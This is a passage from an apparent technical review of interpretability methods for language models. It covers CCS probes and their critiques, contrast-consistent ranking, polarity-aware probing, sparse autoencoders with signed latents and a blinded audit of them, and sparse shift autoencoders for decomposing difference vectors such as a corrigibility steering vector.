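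With random words, both probes improved a lot, and the advantage held across six models. With Alice's opinion, only CCS improved much. Few of the original CCS probes on Mistral-7B had matched Alice's opinion, even though most were near chance on the reviews. Probes on other models matched it more often, but less often than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

Cluster normalisation didn't reduce the effect of prompt wording. On a set of true and false claims, PCA scored 66% with a plain prompt and 79% with the Professor Smith prompt, with or without clustering. Within each condition, every text has the same prompt, so there are no prompt differences to cluster. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

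### Ranking several items

*Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extended CCS from yes/no questions to rankings, such as countries by size or product reviews by how favourable they are. A list of eight items gives 28 pairs, so one ranking task can supply enough data to train a probe. The direct extension is to ask a question like "Is Russia larger than China?" for every pair, but the answers can be circular, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

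Their *contrast-consistent ranking* mostly avoids this by giving each item a score of its own. They run a prompt such as "The size of China is …" for each country and use a linear probe to turn the activation at the blank into a score $s$. Scores on a single scale can't be circular. One of their objectives adds up, over all pairs of items,

$$\min\left\{\max(0,\, s_A - s_B + m),\; \max(0,\, s_B - s_A + m)\right\},$$

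where $m$ is a fixed margin. Another uses three items at a time and penalises the probe unless one item is clearly closer to A than to B, or the reverse. A third scores the whole list at once and pushes the items towards different ranks.

On six datasets, these probes ranked items better than direct prompting did for two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2 (100–124 million parameters). For the much larger MPT-7B, they were about as good as prompting. The three-item objective did best on average. Probes trained on some rankings also worked on others, particularly when the tasks were similar, such as ordering adjectives by intensity.

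More items don't solve the identification problem, however. The pairwise objective above simplifies to $\max(0,\, m - |s_A - s_B|)$, which only requires the scores to differ by at least $m$. Ordering countries by population or alphabetically could satisfy it as well as ordering them by size. Any of the 24 possible orders of four items can also minimise the objective for whole lists. Size is a likely result because the prompt mentions it, which should make it prominent at the blank. The direction also remains undetermined, and Stoehr and colleagues count a ranking and its reverse as the same. They reply to Farquhar and colleagues that the criticism matters less for them because they mainly want accurate rankings, which they can check on unseen lists.

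### Polarity-aware probing

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, November 2025) proposes a way to check whether a CCS probe's answers to two statements on the same topic are consistent with each other. One statement is safe, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and the other is harmful, such as "Women are too emotional to lead". Each appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gives four probe outputs. The check uses an ordinary CCS probe and isn't meant to make it more accurate.

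Write $s$ for the safe statement and $r$ for the harmful one. The *contradiction index* is

$$p(s^+)\,p(r^+) + p(s^-)\,p(r^-),$$

which is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. *Polar consistency* measures how far accepting one statement matches rejecting the other. It is the average of $(p(s^+) - p(r^-))^2$ and $(p(s^-) - p(r^+))^2$, with a minus sign if the probe prefers the safe statement under one ending and the harmful one under the other. For outputs of 0.92 and 0.08 on the safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 on the harmful one, the contradiction index is 0.17 and polar consistency is 0.001. Lower is better for both, except that a negative polar consistency indicates a contradiction. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything also gets a perfect 0 for polar consistency, so the contradiction index, which would be 0.5, has to expose it.

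Sadiekh and colleagues applied this to 16 models with up to nine billion parameters. In models with at least two billion parameters, 28% of layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. Instruction-trained models tended to do better on all three measures. Among the accurate layers of the large models, the typical contradiction index was still 0.41, not far below the 0.5 of an uninformative probe.

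As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" in pairs where one statement negates the other. In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. Switching between plain negations and freely reworded opposites changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. So the probes respond to how "not" changes a sentence's meaning, not just to the presence of an extra word.

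The check rules out some of the properties that CCS does not. A probe that sorts statements by topic scores a statement and its negation alike, so the probe's contradiction index would be 1. But negating a statement also reverses whether it is harmful and whether most people would agree with it, so a probe for either property could pass with perfect scores without measuring truth.

### What remains of the original claim

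Burns had expected such objections and argued in 2022 that only a few features would be as consistent as truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. These beliefs can be consistent too, since a coherent person who thinks a review is positive also thinks that it isn't negative. Adding more rules of logic wouldn't exclude these features, because a coherent person's beliefs also satisfy those rules. Even if the list were short, researchers would still need another way to choose from it.

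The claim that truth is unusual in being consistent under negation has therefore failed as a justification for the method. However, when the questions are balanced and the prompt contains no strong distraction, the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations often varies a lot with the right answer, which lets us find a useful direction without labels. The DeBERTa result also shows that activations can contain an answer that is hard to recover from the output, though it doesn't show whether the model believes that answer.

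This method is an easy way to find a candidate direction, which someone with even a few dozen reliable labels can then test. Supervised truth probes use labels from the start, but negated statements cause problems for them. Burns and colleagues designed CCS for questions where we have no reliable labels, so we couldn't use this test to check whether the probe had found the truth or Alice's opinion.

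## Sparse autoencoders whose latents can be negative

A contrast direction or a CCS probe captures one property at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds thousands of directions at once without labels, which might make it a more neutral way to find out whether a network stores opposites on signed axes, provided its latents can be negative. An ordinary SAE's latents can't go below zero. In 2025 and 2026 researchers built SAEs with signed latents and tested whether the two sides of a latent have opposite meanings.

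### Two latents for one line

A ReLU SAE needs two latents, with dictionary directions $d$ and $-d$, to reconstruct activations on both sides of a signed axis along $d$.

Many newer SAEs replace ReLU with a different rule, but their latents still can't be negative. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it reaches a positive threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. In practice the $k$ largest are nearly always positive, and a ReLU sets any negative ones to zero.

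Classical sparse coding, the older technique behind SAEs, has no such restriction. It looks for a dictionary $D$ and coefficients $z$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert h - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

where $R$ penalises coefficients that aren't zero. A negative coefficient just means that the activation extends backwards along a dictionary direction. Sparse coding finds the coefficients for each input by repeated optimisation, whereas an SAE's encoder estimates them in one pass.

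*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that the usual encoders correspond to a single step of this optimisation, starting with all coefficients at zero. If $R$ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, the step gives a shifted ReLU. If $R$ is the number of nonzero coefficients, the step gives JumpReLU, and a fixed limit of $k$ nonzero coefficients gives TopK. In all three cases we also have to forbid negative coefficients, although sparsity doesn't require this.

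Opposite pairs of latents occur in real SAEs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked for them in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they searched for another whose encoder and decoder directions were both opposite to its own. They scored each pair by multiplying the two cosines, so a score of 1 means exactly opposite. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend was the same in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs.

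*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) analyzes the simplest case, an SAE that encodes a single number. The best solution has one latent if the number is sparse and two opposite latents if it is dense. Each latent in the pair covers only one side of zero, which fits the observation that these frequently active latents never fire on more than half of the tokens. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative latent values.

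Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that opposite pairs also halve the dictionary's capacity. The pairs make it harder to prove that separate training runs will find the same latents, because the relevant theorems require that no two dictionary directions be nearly parallel or nearly opposite.

### AbsTopK

Zhu and colleagues' solution is to keep the $k$ entries with the largest *absolute* values, along with their signs. Suppose the encoder computes (3, −4, 1, 0.5, −2) and $k$ is 2:

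| Rule | Latents |
|---|---|
| TopK | (3, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| AbsTopK | (3, −4, 0, 0, 0) |

If the five dictionary directions are perpendicular unit vectors and the numbers are the activation's components along them, TopK leaves a squared error of 20.25 and AbsTopK leaves 5.25. A TopK SAE could match AbsTopK's error with a sixth latent whose direction is opposite to the second's. The encoder would compute 4 for that latent, and TopK would keep the 3 and the 4.

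In general, an AbsTopK SAE is equivalent to a TopK SAE with twice as many latents, arranged in exactly opposite pairs. Comparing the two at equal width therefore favors AbsTopK, which can use twice as many directions.

Zhu and colleagues made this comparison on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, and also included JumpReLU. Every SAE had 16 latents per activation dimension. AbsTopK reconstructed the activations better at most levels of sparsity, as we might expect from the extra directions.

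They then ran seven tasks, six of them from SAEBench, a standard set. With two layers per model, these six give 48 comparisons. AbsTopK had the best score in 40, tied for best in one and lost seven. The paper's statement that AbsTopK outperforms the others across the entire suite is therefore too strong. The table also has no error ranges, so it is unclear which differences are reliable.

AbsTopK came first at every layer on two of the tasks, *spurious correlation removal* and *targeted probe perturbation*. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biographies in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, then remove selected latents and measure how far the classifier stops relying on gender. In targeted probe perturbation, they remove the latents for one category and check whether only the probe for that category gets worse. *Sign-Aware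 Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) uses neither measure because a 2026 audit had questioned their reliability.

The remaining task was steering. Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with the mean difference from labelled examples, which earlier work had found better for steering than SAEs. They measured safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and general ability on the MMLU exam. Higher is better for both:

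| Model and layer | HarmBench: AbsTopK | HarmBench: mean difference | MMLU: AbsTopK | MMLU: mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

Without steering, Qwen scored 17.0 on HarmBench and 77.3 on MMLU, and Gemma scored 19.0 and 52.2. The two methods' scores never differ by more than a point, so I consider them about equal. That is a good result for a method that learns its directions without labels, although someone has to pick out the right latent afterwards. TopK and JumpReLU steering lowered Gemma's MMLU score by three to four points, while AbsTopK lowered it by about one.

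To show that one latent can represent two opposed concepts, Zhu and colleagues generated pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used "man" or "woman". They present a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

A signed SAE can learn such a latent even if the network doesn't store gender on a signed axis. In our earlier example, network A had separate detectors, with "he" at (1, 0) and "she" at (0, 1). A signed latent along (0.71, −0.71) would be positive for "he" and negative for "she", and another latent along (0.71, 0.71) could supply the rest of both activations. Conversely, an ordinary SAE finds two latents in a network with one axis. Zhu and colleagues also selected this latent as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of what a typical AbsTopK latent does.

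### The Sign-Aware Gated SAE

An AbsTopK SAE uses $k$ latents for every token, even when fewer would be enough. The *Sign-Aware Gated SAE*, which Wieciech and colleagues at Amazon Web Services introduced in May 2026, lets the number vary. It builds on the gated SAE, which computes whether a latent is active separately from its value. The gated SAE's sparsity penalty affects only the first computation, so it doesn't shrink the values of active latents.

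Each latent has one dictionary direction $d_i$. The encoder takes the activation's reading along it, $t_i = d_i\cdot(h - b)$, where $b$ is the decoder's offset. If we leave out a further learned offset and use the same scale $g_i$ on both sides, the latent's value is

$$a_i = \begin{cases} g_i t_i & \text{if } \alpha_i t_i + \beta_i > \delta_i^+ \\ g_i t_i & \text{if } \alpha_i t_i + \beta_i < -\delta_i^- \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

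The *dead zone* is the range of readings that give a value of zero, and its limits are learned in training. With $\alpha_i = g_i = 1$, $\beta_i = 0$ and both thresholds at 2, readings of 3, 1.5 and −3 give values of 3, 0 and −3. The decoder multiplies each value by the same $d_i$, so the value −3 contributes $-3d_i$. Gating avoids the shrinkage that occurs when an SAE subtracts its threshold from the active values, which here would give 1 and −1 instead of 3 and −3.

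The original design has separate scales for the two sides, but these turned out to be unnecessary. Separate thresholds are also unnecessary, because changing $\beta_i$ can make any two thresholds equal. In one test, a version with one threshold and one scale explained 71.9% of the variance, compared with 71.7% for the full version. Wieciech and colleagues recommend the simpler version.

How many latents should this save? Suppose there are $H$ features, an ordinary SAE has one latent for each, and a share $p$ of the features come in exactly opposed pairs. The pairs need $pH/2$ signed latents and the other features need $(1-p)H$, so the total is

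$$H_\pm = (1-p)H + \frac{pH}{2} = H\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right).$$

If 20% of 10,000 features are in pairs, we need 9,000 signed latents. We can halve the width only if every feature has an opposite. The extra thresholds and scales add few parameters, so for activations with 2,048 dimensions, the signed SAE has fewer parameters than an unsigned one when $p$ exceeds about 0.3%.

The argument works when the data fit its assumption. On synthetic data with 128 signed axes, 128 signed latents reconstructed the inputs almost exactly as well as 256 ordinary latents, and clearly better than 128. Axes are harder to recover when they overlap. In another test, Wieciech and colleagues placed 16 opposed pairs in two dimensions. When two or more pairs were active together, fewer than 5% of the pairs had a single latent that reliably represented both members.

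### Half as many latents on real models

Nobody knows $p$ for real models. Wieciech and colleagues compared a signed SAE with 16,384 latents to an ordinary gated SAE with 32,768 in six settings. These were the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream at a middle layer of each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The table shows the signed SAE's result minus the ordinary one's when about 64 latents are active per token. $R^2$ is the share of variance that the reconstruction explains, and an unused latent is one that never activates.

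| Setting | Difference in $R^2$ | Difference in unused latents (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP | +0.016 | −73.5 |
| Pythia, attention | −0.008 | −34.9 |
| Pythia, residual stream | +0.0005 | −54.3 |
| SmolLM3, MLP | +0.022 | −82.0 |
| SmolLM3, attention | −0.007 | −62.2 |
| SmolLM3, residual stream | −0.001 | −41.3 |

In three settings (both MLP outputs and Pythia's residual stream), the signed SAE matched or beat the ordinary SAE on both measures at every sparsity level where the two could be compared. In the other three, the ordinary SAE reconstructed better, by up to 0.025, when many latents were active.

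Unused latents undermine this apparent confirmation of the width argument. At Pythia's MLP output, about 74% of the ordinary SAE's latents never activated, which left roughly 8,600 in use. Nearly all of the 16,384 signed latents were in use, so the signed SAE had almost twice as many working latents at half the width. An ordinary gated SAE with 16,384 latents also had roughly 8,600 in use, so doubling the width added hardly any. Because the formula assumes that every latent is used, we can't tell from this comparison whether features come in opposed pairs.

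The practical benefit is real all the same. At equal width, the signed SAE explained more variance than the ordinary one at both MLP outputs, by 0.017 and 0.013. But merely allowing negative values isn't enough. In the same experiments, a full-width AbsTopK SAE had no unused latents at Pythia's MLP output and an $R^2$ of only 0.666, below the ordinary gated SAE's 0.711. (The encoders differed in other ways too, so we can't attribute the gap to the choice of rule alone.)

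At the full width of 32,768 latents, the signed SAE worked well in five settings but failed in the residual stream of SmolLM3. Its $R^2$ there was about zero, no better than always predicting the average activation, while the other SAEs reached at least 0.99. The failure typically began within a few steps of when training started to adjust the thresholds.

The half-width SAE didn't fail there, but its training also differed in resetting the thresholds of unused latents. Earlier half-width runs without these resets often collapsed, while no run with resets collapsed at either width, though a few full-width runs with resets got somewhat worse. Wieciech and colleagues therefore recommend combining the resets with small initial thresholds, and warn against attributing the failure to width alone.

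### A blinded audit of the two sides

We can't tell from reconstruction scores what the latents mean. Wieciech and colleagues argue for signed latents using the example of a latent with "pressure too high" on one side and "pressure too low" on the other. After submitting the paper, they tested whether real latents have opposite sides like these.

They sampled 25 latents that were active on both sides from the half-width SAE in each of the six settings, 150 in all. The sample covered different activation frequencies and different balances between positive and negative values, and they fixed the random seed before looking at any text. For each side of a latent, they collected the eight passages where it was most strongly active and four chosen at random from the others where it was active. Each passage included the highlighted active token, with up to 31 tokens before it and up to 31 after.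 They removed the latent's values and any indication of which side was positive.

Two language models served as judges, working independently and seeing the material in different random orders. Each judge first described the two sides separately, then chose one of four labels for their relation:

- coherent opposition
- same subject area, but not opposed
- unrelated
- impossible to determine

The judges also saw several kinds of control without knowing what they were:

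- 30 pairs of sides taken from different latents at random
- 30 signed latents from AbsTopK SAEs
- 30 pairs of ordinary latents from gated SAEs, matched so that their directions were nearly opposite
- 12 items in which both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent
- 10 calibration items with known answers

AbsTopK was therefore part of the audit, and its latents went through the same procedure as the others.

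The judges agreed on 135 of the Sign-Aware SAE's latents and found coherent opposition in two of them, or 1.5% (95% confidence interval: 0 to 4.7%). The rate for random pairs was 0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Wieciech and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that their latents would do better than the random controls, and the results didn't support it. They report that nameable opposition was also rare for all the baselines.

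Most latents had sides that seemed to have nothing to do with each other:

| Material | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Sign-Aware Gated SAE latents | 64% |
| AbsTopK latents | 59% |
| Opposite pairs of ordinary latents | 63% |
| Random pairs | 65% |

The similarity between the rows matters more than the percentages. The judges called only 65% of the random pairs unrelated, even though these pairs came from different latents, so they missed many unrelated pairs. The judges also agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

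The judges may have missed some genuine opposites. They correctly labelled all four calibration items with a clear opposition, but when both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent, they recognised a relation in only 75% of cases. A bigger limitation is that both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of the latents, and it is hard to name an opposition between things one can't describe. Even among those latents, two successes would be a rate of about 4%.

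One of the two exceptions is a latent in Pythia's residual stream. Both judges independently described one side as concrete or countable nouns and the other as abstract plurals.

The result is less precise for AbsTopK because the audit sampled only 30 of its latents. Even if none of them had shown opposition, the true rate could be nearly 10%. So the man/woman latent may well be genuine, and an SAE with tens of thousands of latents could contain many like it. But the audit gives no reason to expect a randomly chosen latent to be like this, and it is better evidence about typical latents than an example Zhu and colleagues chose because it worked.

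Wieciech and colleagues say the same about their own selected examples. One latent in Pythia's attention output is positive in a passage about Parent Revolution, an education-reform group, and negative in text about Rupert Murdoch's media. The paper calls this its motivating case, but the two topics are related at best, not opposites.

Why do unrelated things share a latent? The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and opposed meanings earn no extra credit. Suppose two equally common features never occur together, and the cosine between their directions is $c \le 0$. If one signed latent has to represent both, the smallest possible average squared error, as a share of their squared length, is

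$$\frac{1 + c}{2}.$$

This is zero for exactly opposite directions, regardless of what they represent, and ½ for perpendicular ones. Training therefore favors opposite pairs, but when latents are scarce it may also pair directions that are less opposed. The network itself may also represent unrelated features with opposite directions, as the toy models of superposition did.

The SAE's design also strongly affects how many latents look two-sided. At Pythia's MLP output, about 94% of AbsTopK's active latents had a fairly even balance between positive and negative, compared with 5% in the full-width Sign-Aware SAE. Both SAEs learned from the same activations, so a two-sided latent is weak evidence that the network itself has a signed axis there.

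### Interventions in both directions

The two sides of a latent might still have opposite effects on the model's output, even if nobody can name them as opposites. To test this, Wieciech and colleagues changed the value of one latent at a time, leaving everything else in the activation alone:

$$h' = h + (a^* - a_i)\,d_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the latent's current value and $a^*$ is the new one. They did this for 146 of the 150 latents, as well as the 30 AbsTopK latents and the 30 pairs of ordinary latents. Each signed latent got seven different values, from strongly negative to strongly positive within its normal range, in 12 new passages where it was active.

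They recorded how each of the two extreme values changed the log probability of every possible next token. The *sign-consistency score* is minus the correlation between the two sets of changes. It is 1 if the tokens that become more likely at one extreme become less likely at the other by proportional amounts, and −1 if both extremes have the same effect.

| Intervention | Sign-consistency score |
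|---|---|
| Sign-Aware Gated SAE latents | 0.83 on average |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Opposite pairs of ordinary latents | −0.38 to −0.71 |
| Random directions, same size of change | −0.35 to −0.49 |

The Sign-Aware latents averaged at least 0.92 in all three Pythia settings. In SmolLM3 they averaged 0.80 for the MLP output and the residual stream but only 0.52 for attention. The effects mostly grew steadily as the value changed, and the edits hardly affected the model's overall prediction error. AbsTopK did about as well, so the advantage seems to come from signed latents rather than from the gates and dead zones.

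This result is useful for steering, because we can adjust one signed latent in either direction to get opposite effects. It tells us less about what the latents mean. If a model responded perfectly linearly, adding and subtracting any vector would have exactly opposite effects, and every direction would score 1. Random directions scored below zero because pushing the activation either way made the predictions worse in similar ways. The high scores therefore show that the model responds fairly regularly along the learned directions, over the range of values that these latents normally take. A latent could score very well even if its two sides represented unrelated topics, such as football and tax law.

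The poor result for ordinary pairs is more puzzling. If two latents had exactly opposite directions, raising one would move the activation in the same direction as lowering the other, so the pair should work like a signed latent for changes of the same size. The negative scores suggest that the matched pairs were only roughly opposite, or that the edits took the latents outside the range where the model responds predictably. Two latents with fairly opposite directions therefore can't be assumed to form one axis, though an axis split into two latents may still be controllable in both directions.

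Sun and colleagues had successfully steered Gemma 2 2B with such pairs. They gave the model a text, pushed its activations towards one latent of a pair or the other, and asked a language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For several pairs in the middle layers, the continuation reliably moved towards the intended topic. The latents in these pairs were frequently active and had very nearly opposite directions, which may explain why they worked better than the pairs from the gated SAEs.

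The topics at the two ends changed from text to text. In one text, a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. For the strongest pairs, the judge found at most about 5% of the continuations unclear when it saw examples from the same text, but between 53% and 80% when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction may track which of a text's topics is active, rather than represent any fixed topic. If signed latents sometimes do the same, the blinded audit would probably label them unrelated, because mixing passages from many texts would hide a contrast that exists only within each text.

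## Sparse autoencoders applied to differences between activations

A mean difference gives a direction for steering a model but doesn't show what the direction consists of. An obvious way to find out is to run the direction through an SAE already trained on the same layer and see which latents become active. If a "corrigibility" vector turned out to include latents for software or politeness, we could remove them.

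In early work, researchers using GPT-2 XL found that some of the active latents had no obvious connection to the behaviour, and that removing these sometimes improved the steering. Others found that steering vectors rebuilt by an SAE were much worse than the originals at tasks like translating English into Spanish. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, give two reasons for these results. Difference vectors are unlike the activations SAEs learn from, and an ordinary SAE can't represent their negative parts.

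### Why an ordinary SAE misreads a difference vector

Mayne and colleagues computed a corrigibility vector from 290 contrast pairs in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They used layer 14, where steering worked best, and decomposed the vector with a public SAE that has 16,384 latents.

The corrigibility vector was far shorter than the activations at that layer. The encoder multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a fixed offset, $b_{\text{enc}}$, so when the input is short, the offset mostly determines which latents are active. The SAE gave similar results for a vector of zeros. The most active latent, number 4888, had a value of 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for the zeros. The next had values of 36.3 and 35.9, and four of the top five latents were the same. These two latents were also the top two for vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and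 refusal. The corrigibility vector had some influence, since its third most active latent wasn't among the top five for the zeros, but most of the decomposition would have looked the same without it.

Lengthening the difference vector doesn't solve the problem, because subtraction has removed the *default components*, which are present in activations whatever the text is about. Suppose every activation has a reading of about −80 for some latent, and the encoder adds an offset of +80 to compensate. An ordinary activation then gives the latent a value near zero. In a difference vector the −80 has cancelled, so the latent gets a value of 80. Multiplying the vector by ten leaves the cancelled component at zero. Latent 4888 followed this pattern.

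To test for negative parts, Mayne and colleagues decomposed the activations for the two groups of prompts separately. Of the latents that were active for either group, 51.2% were more active for the negative prompts. The same was true of between 44 and 58 of the 100 latents that differed most between the groups for each of the seven behaviours. We should expect about half, since swapping the groups turns every positive difference into a negative one. An ordinary SAE gives the latents with negative differences a value of zero, so about half of the relevant latents are missing from its decomposition of the difference.

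An SAE can also represent a negative component as a positive value for the wrong latent. Latent 14004 was strongly active for the negative prompts but not for the positive ones, so the corrigibility vector should have a negative component along its direction. That direction has a cosine of −0.82 with the direction of latent 3517, which was rarely active for either group. Subtracting one unit of 14004's direction increases the projection onto 3517's direction as much as adding 0.82 units of 3517's direction would, so the SAE gave 14004 a value of zero and 3517 a positive value.

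An SAE with signed latents could represent the negative parts of a difference, but it would not restore the missing default components. Mayne and colleagues propose running both members of each pair through the SAE and then subtracting their latents. If the latents are (3, 0) for one text and (0, 2) for the other, the difference is (3, −2). The SAE then receives only ordinary activations, but each difference contains the errors of two reconstructions.

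They also doubt that a steering vector has a single correct decomposition. If two one-sided detectors have opposite directions, adding the steering vector to an activation can switch one on or the other off, depending on the activation, so we can't tell from the vector alone which will happen.

### Training on the differences themselves

Another solution is to train a new autoencoder on difference vectors, so that they are no longer unusual inputs. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of texts that can differ in several ways at once, without labels for what changed. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in appeal, colour and texture but agree in shape and object.

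They call the underlying properties *concepts* and assume that an activation is a linear function of them, $h = Ac$. Here $c$ lists the value of every concept, and each column of $A$ is one concept's direction. For two texts with activations $h$ and $\tilde h$, the difference vector is

$$d = \tilde h - h = A(\tilde c - c) = A\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the *concept shift*. Concepts that never change within a pair have a shift of zero, so we can drop their columns. This is the main advantage of using differences. A model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which makes it impossible in general to solve $h = Ac$ for $c$. If only a few concepts vary within the pairs, we can solve for $\delta$.

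The *Sparse Shift Autoencoder* (SSAE) estimates the shift from the difference vector and then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat\delta = W_e(d - b_d) + b_e, \qquad \hat d = W_d\hat\delta + b_d.$$

There is no ReLU, so latents can be negative. This suits shifts, which can go in either direction. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert d - \hat d\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\delta\rVert_0 \le \beta,$$

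where $\lVert\hat\delta\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero latents. The limit $\beta$ therefore applies to the average number of concepts that the SSAE treats as having changed. In practice, Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the latents' absolute values instead, because a count has no useful gradient.

Joshi and colleagues prove that the method is *identifiable*, meaning that with enough data it recovers the true concepts, except for their order and scale. Each column of $W_d$ is then a steering vector for one concept. To learn which concept a column represents, someone still has to add it to the model's activations and read the resulting text.

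The proof requires four assumptions:

- **Linear encoding.** The model's activations depend linearly on the concepts.
- **No lost information.** Different shifts in the varying concepts always give different difference vectors (the corresponding part of $A$ is *injective*). There can't be more varying concepts than dimensions, but their directions needn't be anywhere near perpendicular.
- **Shifts in every direction.** The shifts span the whole space of varying concepts, so they don't all follow a fixed proportion, such as gender always shifting twice as much as language.
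- **Enough variety.** For any two varying concepts, some pairs change the first without the second, and others change the second without the first. The sizes of the shifts must also vary continuously.

The variety condition allows many concepts to change at once. It can hold even if all but one of the concepts change in every pair, as long as each concept stays the same in some pairs.

The proof also assumes that the SSAE has exactly as many latents as there are varying concepts and that $\beta$ equals the true average number of changes.

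### How sparsity separates the concepts

Without the limit on nonzero latents, the first three assumptions only guarantee that the latents are some invertible mixture of the concepts. For example, an SSAE with one latent for gender plus language and another for gender minus language could reconstruct every difference vector perfectly, but steering with either latent would change both concepts.

The sparsity limit rules this mixture out. Suppose one third of the pairs change gender, one third change language, and one third change both:

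| What changes | Shift (gender, language) | Mixed latents (sum, difference) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Language | (0, 3) | (3, −3) |
| Both | (2, 3) | (5, −1) |
| *Average number of nonzero entries* | 1.33 | 2 |

The true shifts have 1.33 nonzero entries on average, so setting $\beta$ to 1.33 excludes the mixture. More generally, a latent that mixes two concepts is nonzero whenever either concept changes, unless their contributions cancel. If each concept sometimes changes without the other, the mixed latent is therefore active more often than a latent for one concept alone.

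Now suppose gender and language always change together, with shifts such as (2, 3), (1, −4) and (−3, 1). The true latents and the mixed ones then both average 2 nonzero latents per pair, so sparsity doesn't favor the true ones. If the two shifts were also always equal, a single latent along the combined direction would be enough, and this wrong solution would be sparser than the true one.

A one-way dependence between concepts is also a problem. Suppose language sometimes changes alone, but gender changes only when language does. Latents for "language plus gender" and "gender" are then as sparse as the correct ones. To reconstruct the difference vectors, the second latent's dictionary direction must be the gender direction minus the language direction, so steering with this supposed gender latent would also change the language.

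The sizes of the shifts have to vary because fixed sizes can cancel exactly. If every change has size 1, the shifts in the table become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). For the same shifts, latents for gender and for language minus gender have the values (1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both sets have four nonzero entries, so this mixture meets the sparsity limit as well as the true concepts do.

Nelson and colleagues assume a similar kind of variety to prove that two ordinary SAEs will learn matching latents. Their condition, *sufficient richness*, is that for every concept there are two sets of active concepts that have only that concept in common. It would fail if gender and language were always active together, because any two sets that shared one would also share the other. Proving that the latents match doesn't by itself show that they are the true concepts.

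### Which assumptions real text is likely to break

The assumption that no information is lost seems the hardest to satisfy with ordinary text. Joshi and colleagues suggest that we can make pairs by drawing any two texts at random from a dataset. In a large and varied dataset, nearly every concept, including topic, length, author and style, will then change in some pair. This removes the advantage of using differences, which is that most concepts stay fixed. If the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, different shifts can again give the same difference vector. Carefully matched pairs avoid this, but someone has to design them, and they may still differ in unintended ways.

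The requirement of continuous shifts excludes many properties of interest. For example, if grammatical number is either singular or plural, its shift can only be −1, 0 or 1. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that shifts with finitely many values don't satisfy their assumption. They mention a weaker, more technical condition that would also be enough for the proof, but no condition could extend the proof to the example with fixed sizes, because the wrong latents in that example are as sparse as the right ones. In a real model, the activations for "plural" may vary enough in strength to avoid exact cancellation.

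The proof needs only one kind of exception to satisfy the variety condition, but rare exceptions help little in training. If two concepts change separately in only one pair out of a thousand, the true latents have 1.999 nonzero entries on average and mixed latents have 2, a difference that training errors could easily hide. Truthfulness and politeness may rarely change separately in a chatbot's answers if the people who wrote the examples valued both.

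Linear encoding fails for some features, such as the days of the week. With real text, we also rarely know how many concepts vary or how many change in a typical pair, so we can't set the number of latents and $\beta$ as the proof requires. Joshi and colleagues choose the $\beta$ that gives the most consistent latents across training runs with different random seeds. This is sensible, but the runs can also consistently learn the wrong latents.

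### Experiments with Sparse Shift Autoencoders

The method works almost perfectly on synthetic data that satisfies its assumptions. Joshi and colleagues scored it with the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), which pairs each concept with a different latent and averages the strengths of the correlations within the pairs, so a perfect score is 1. For 3, 4 and 10 varying concepts, the SSAE scored 0.999, 0.999 and 0.993, compared with 0.87, 0.84 and 0.77 for a simple affine baseline.

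For language models, they took final-layer activations at the last token from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. Four of the datasets consist of word pairs, with about 100–200 samples each:

- English and French names for household objects
- masculine and feminine words, such as "king" and "queen"
- words that differ in gender, language or both
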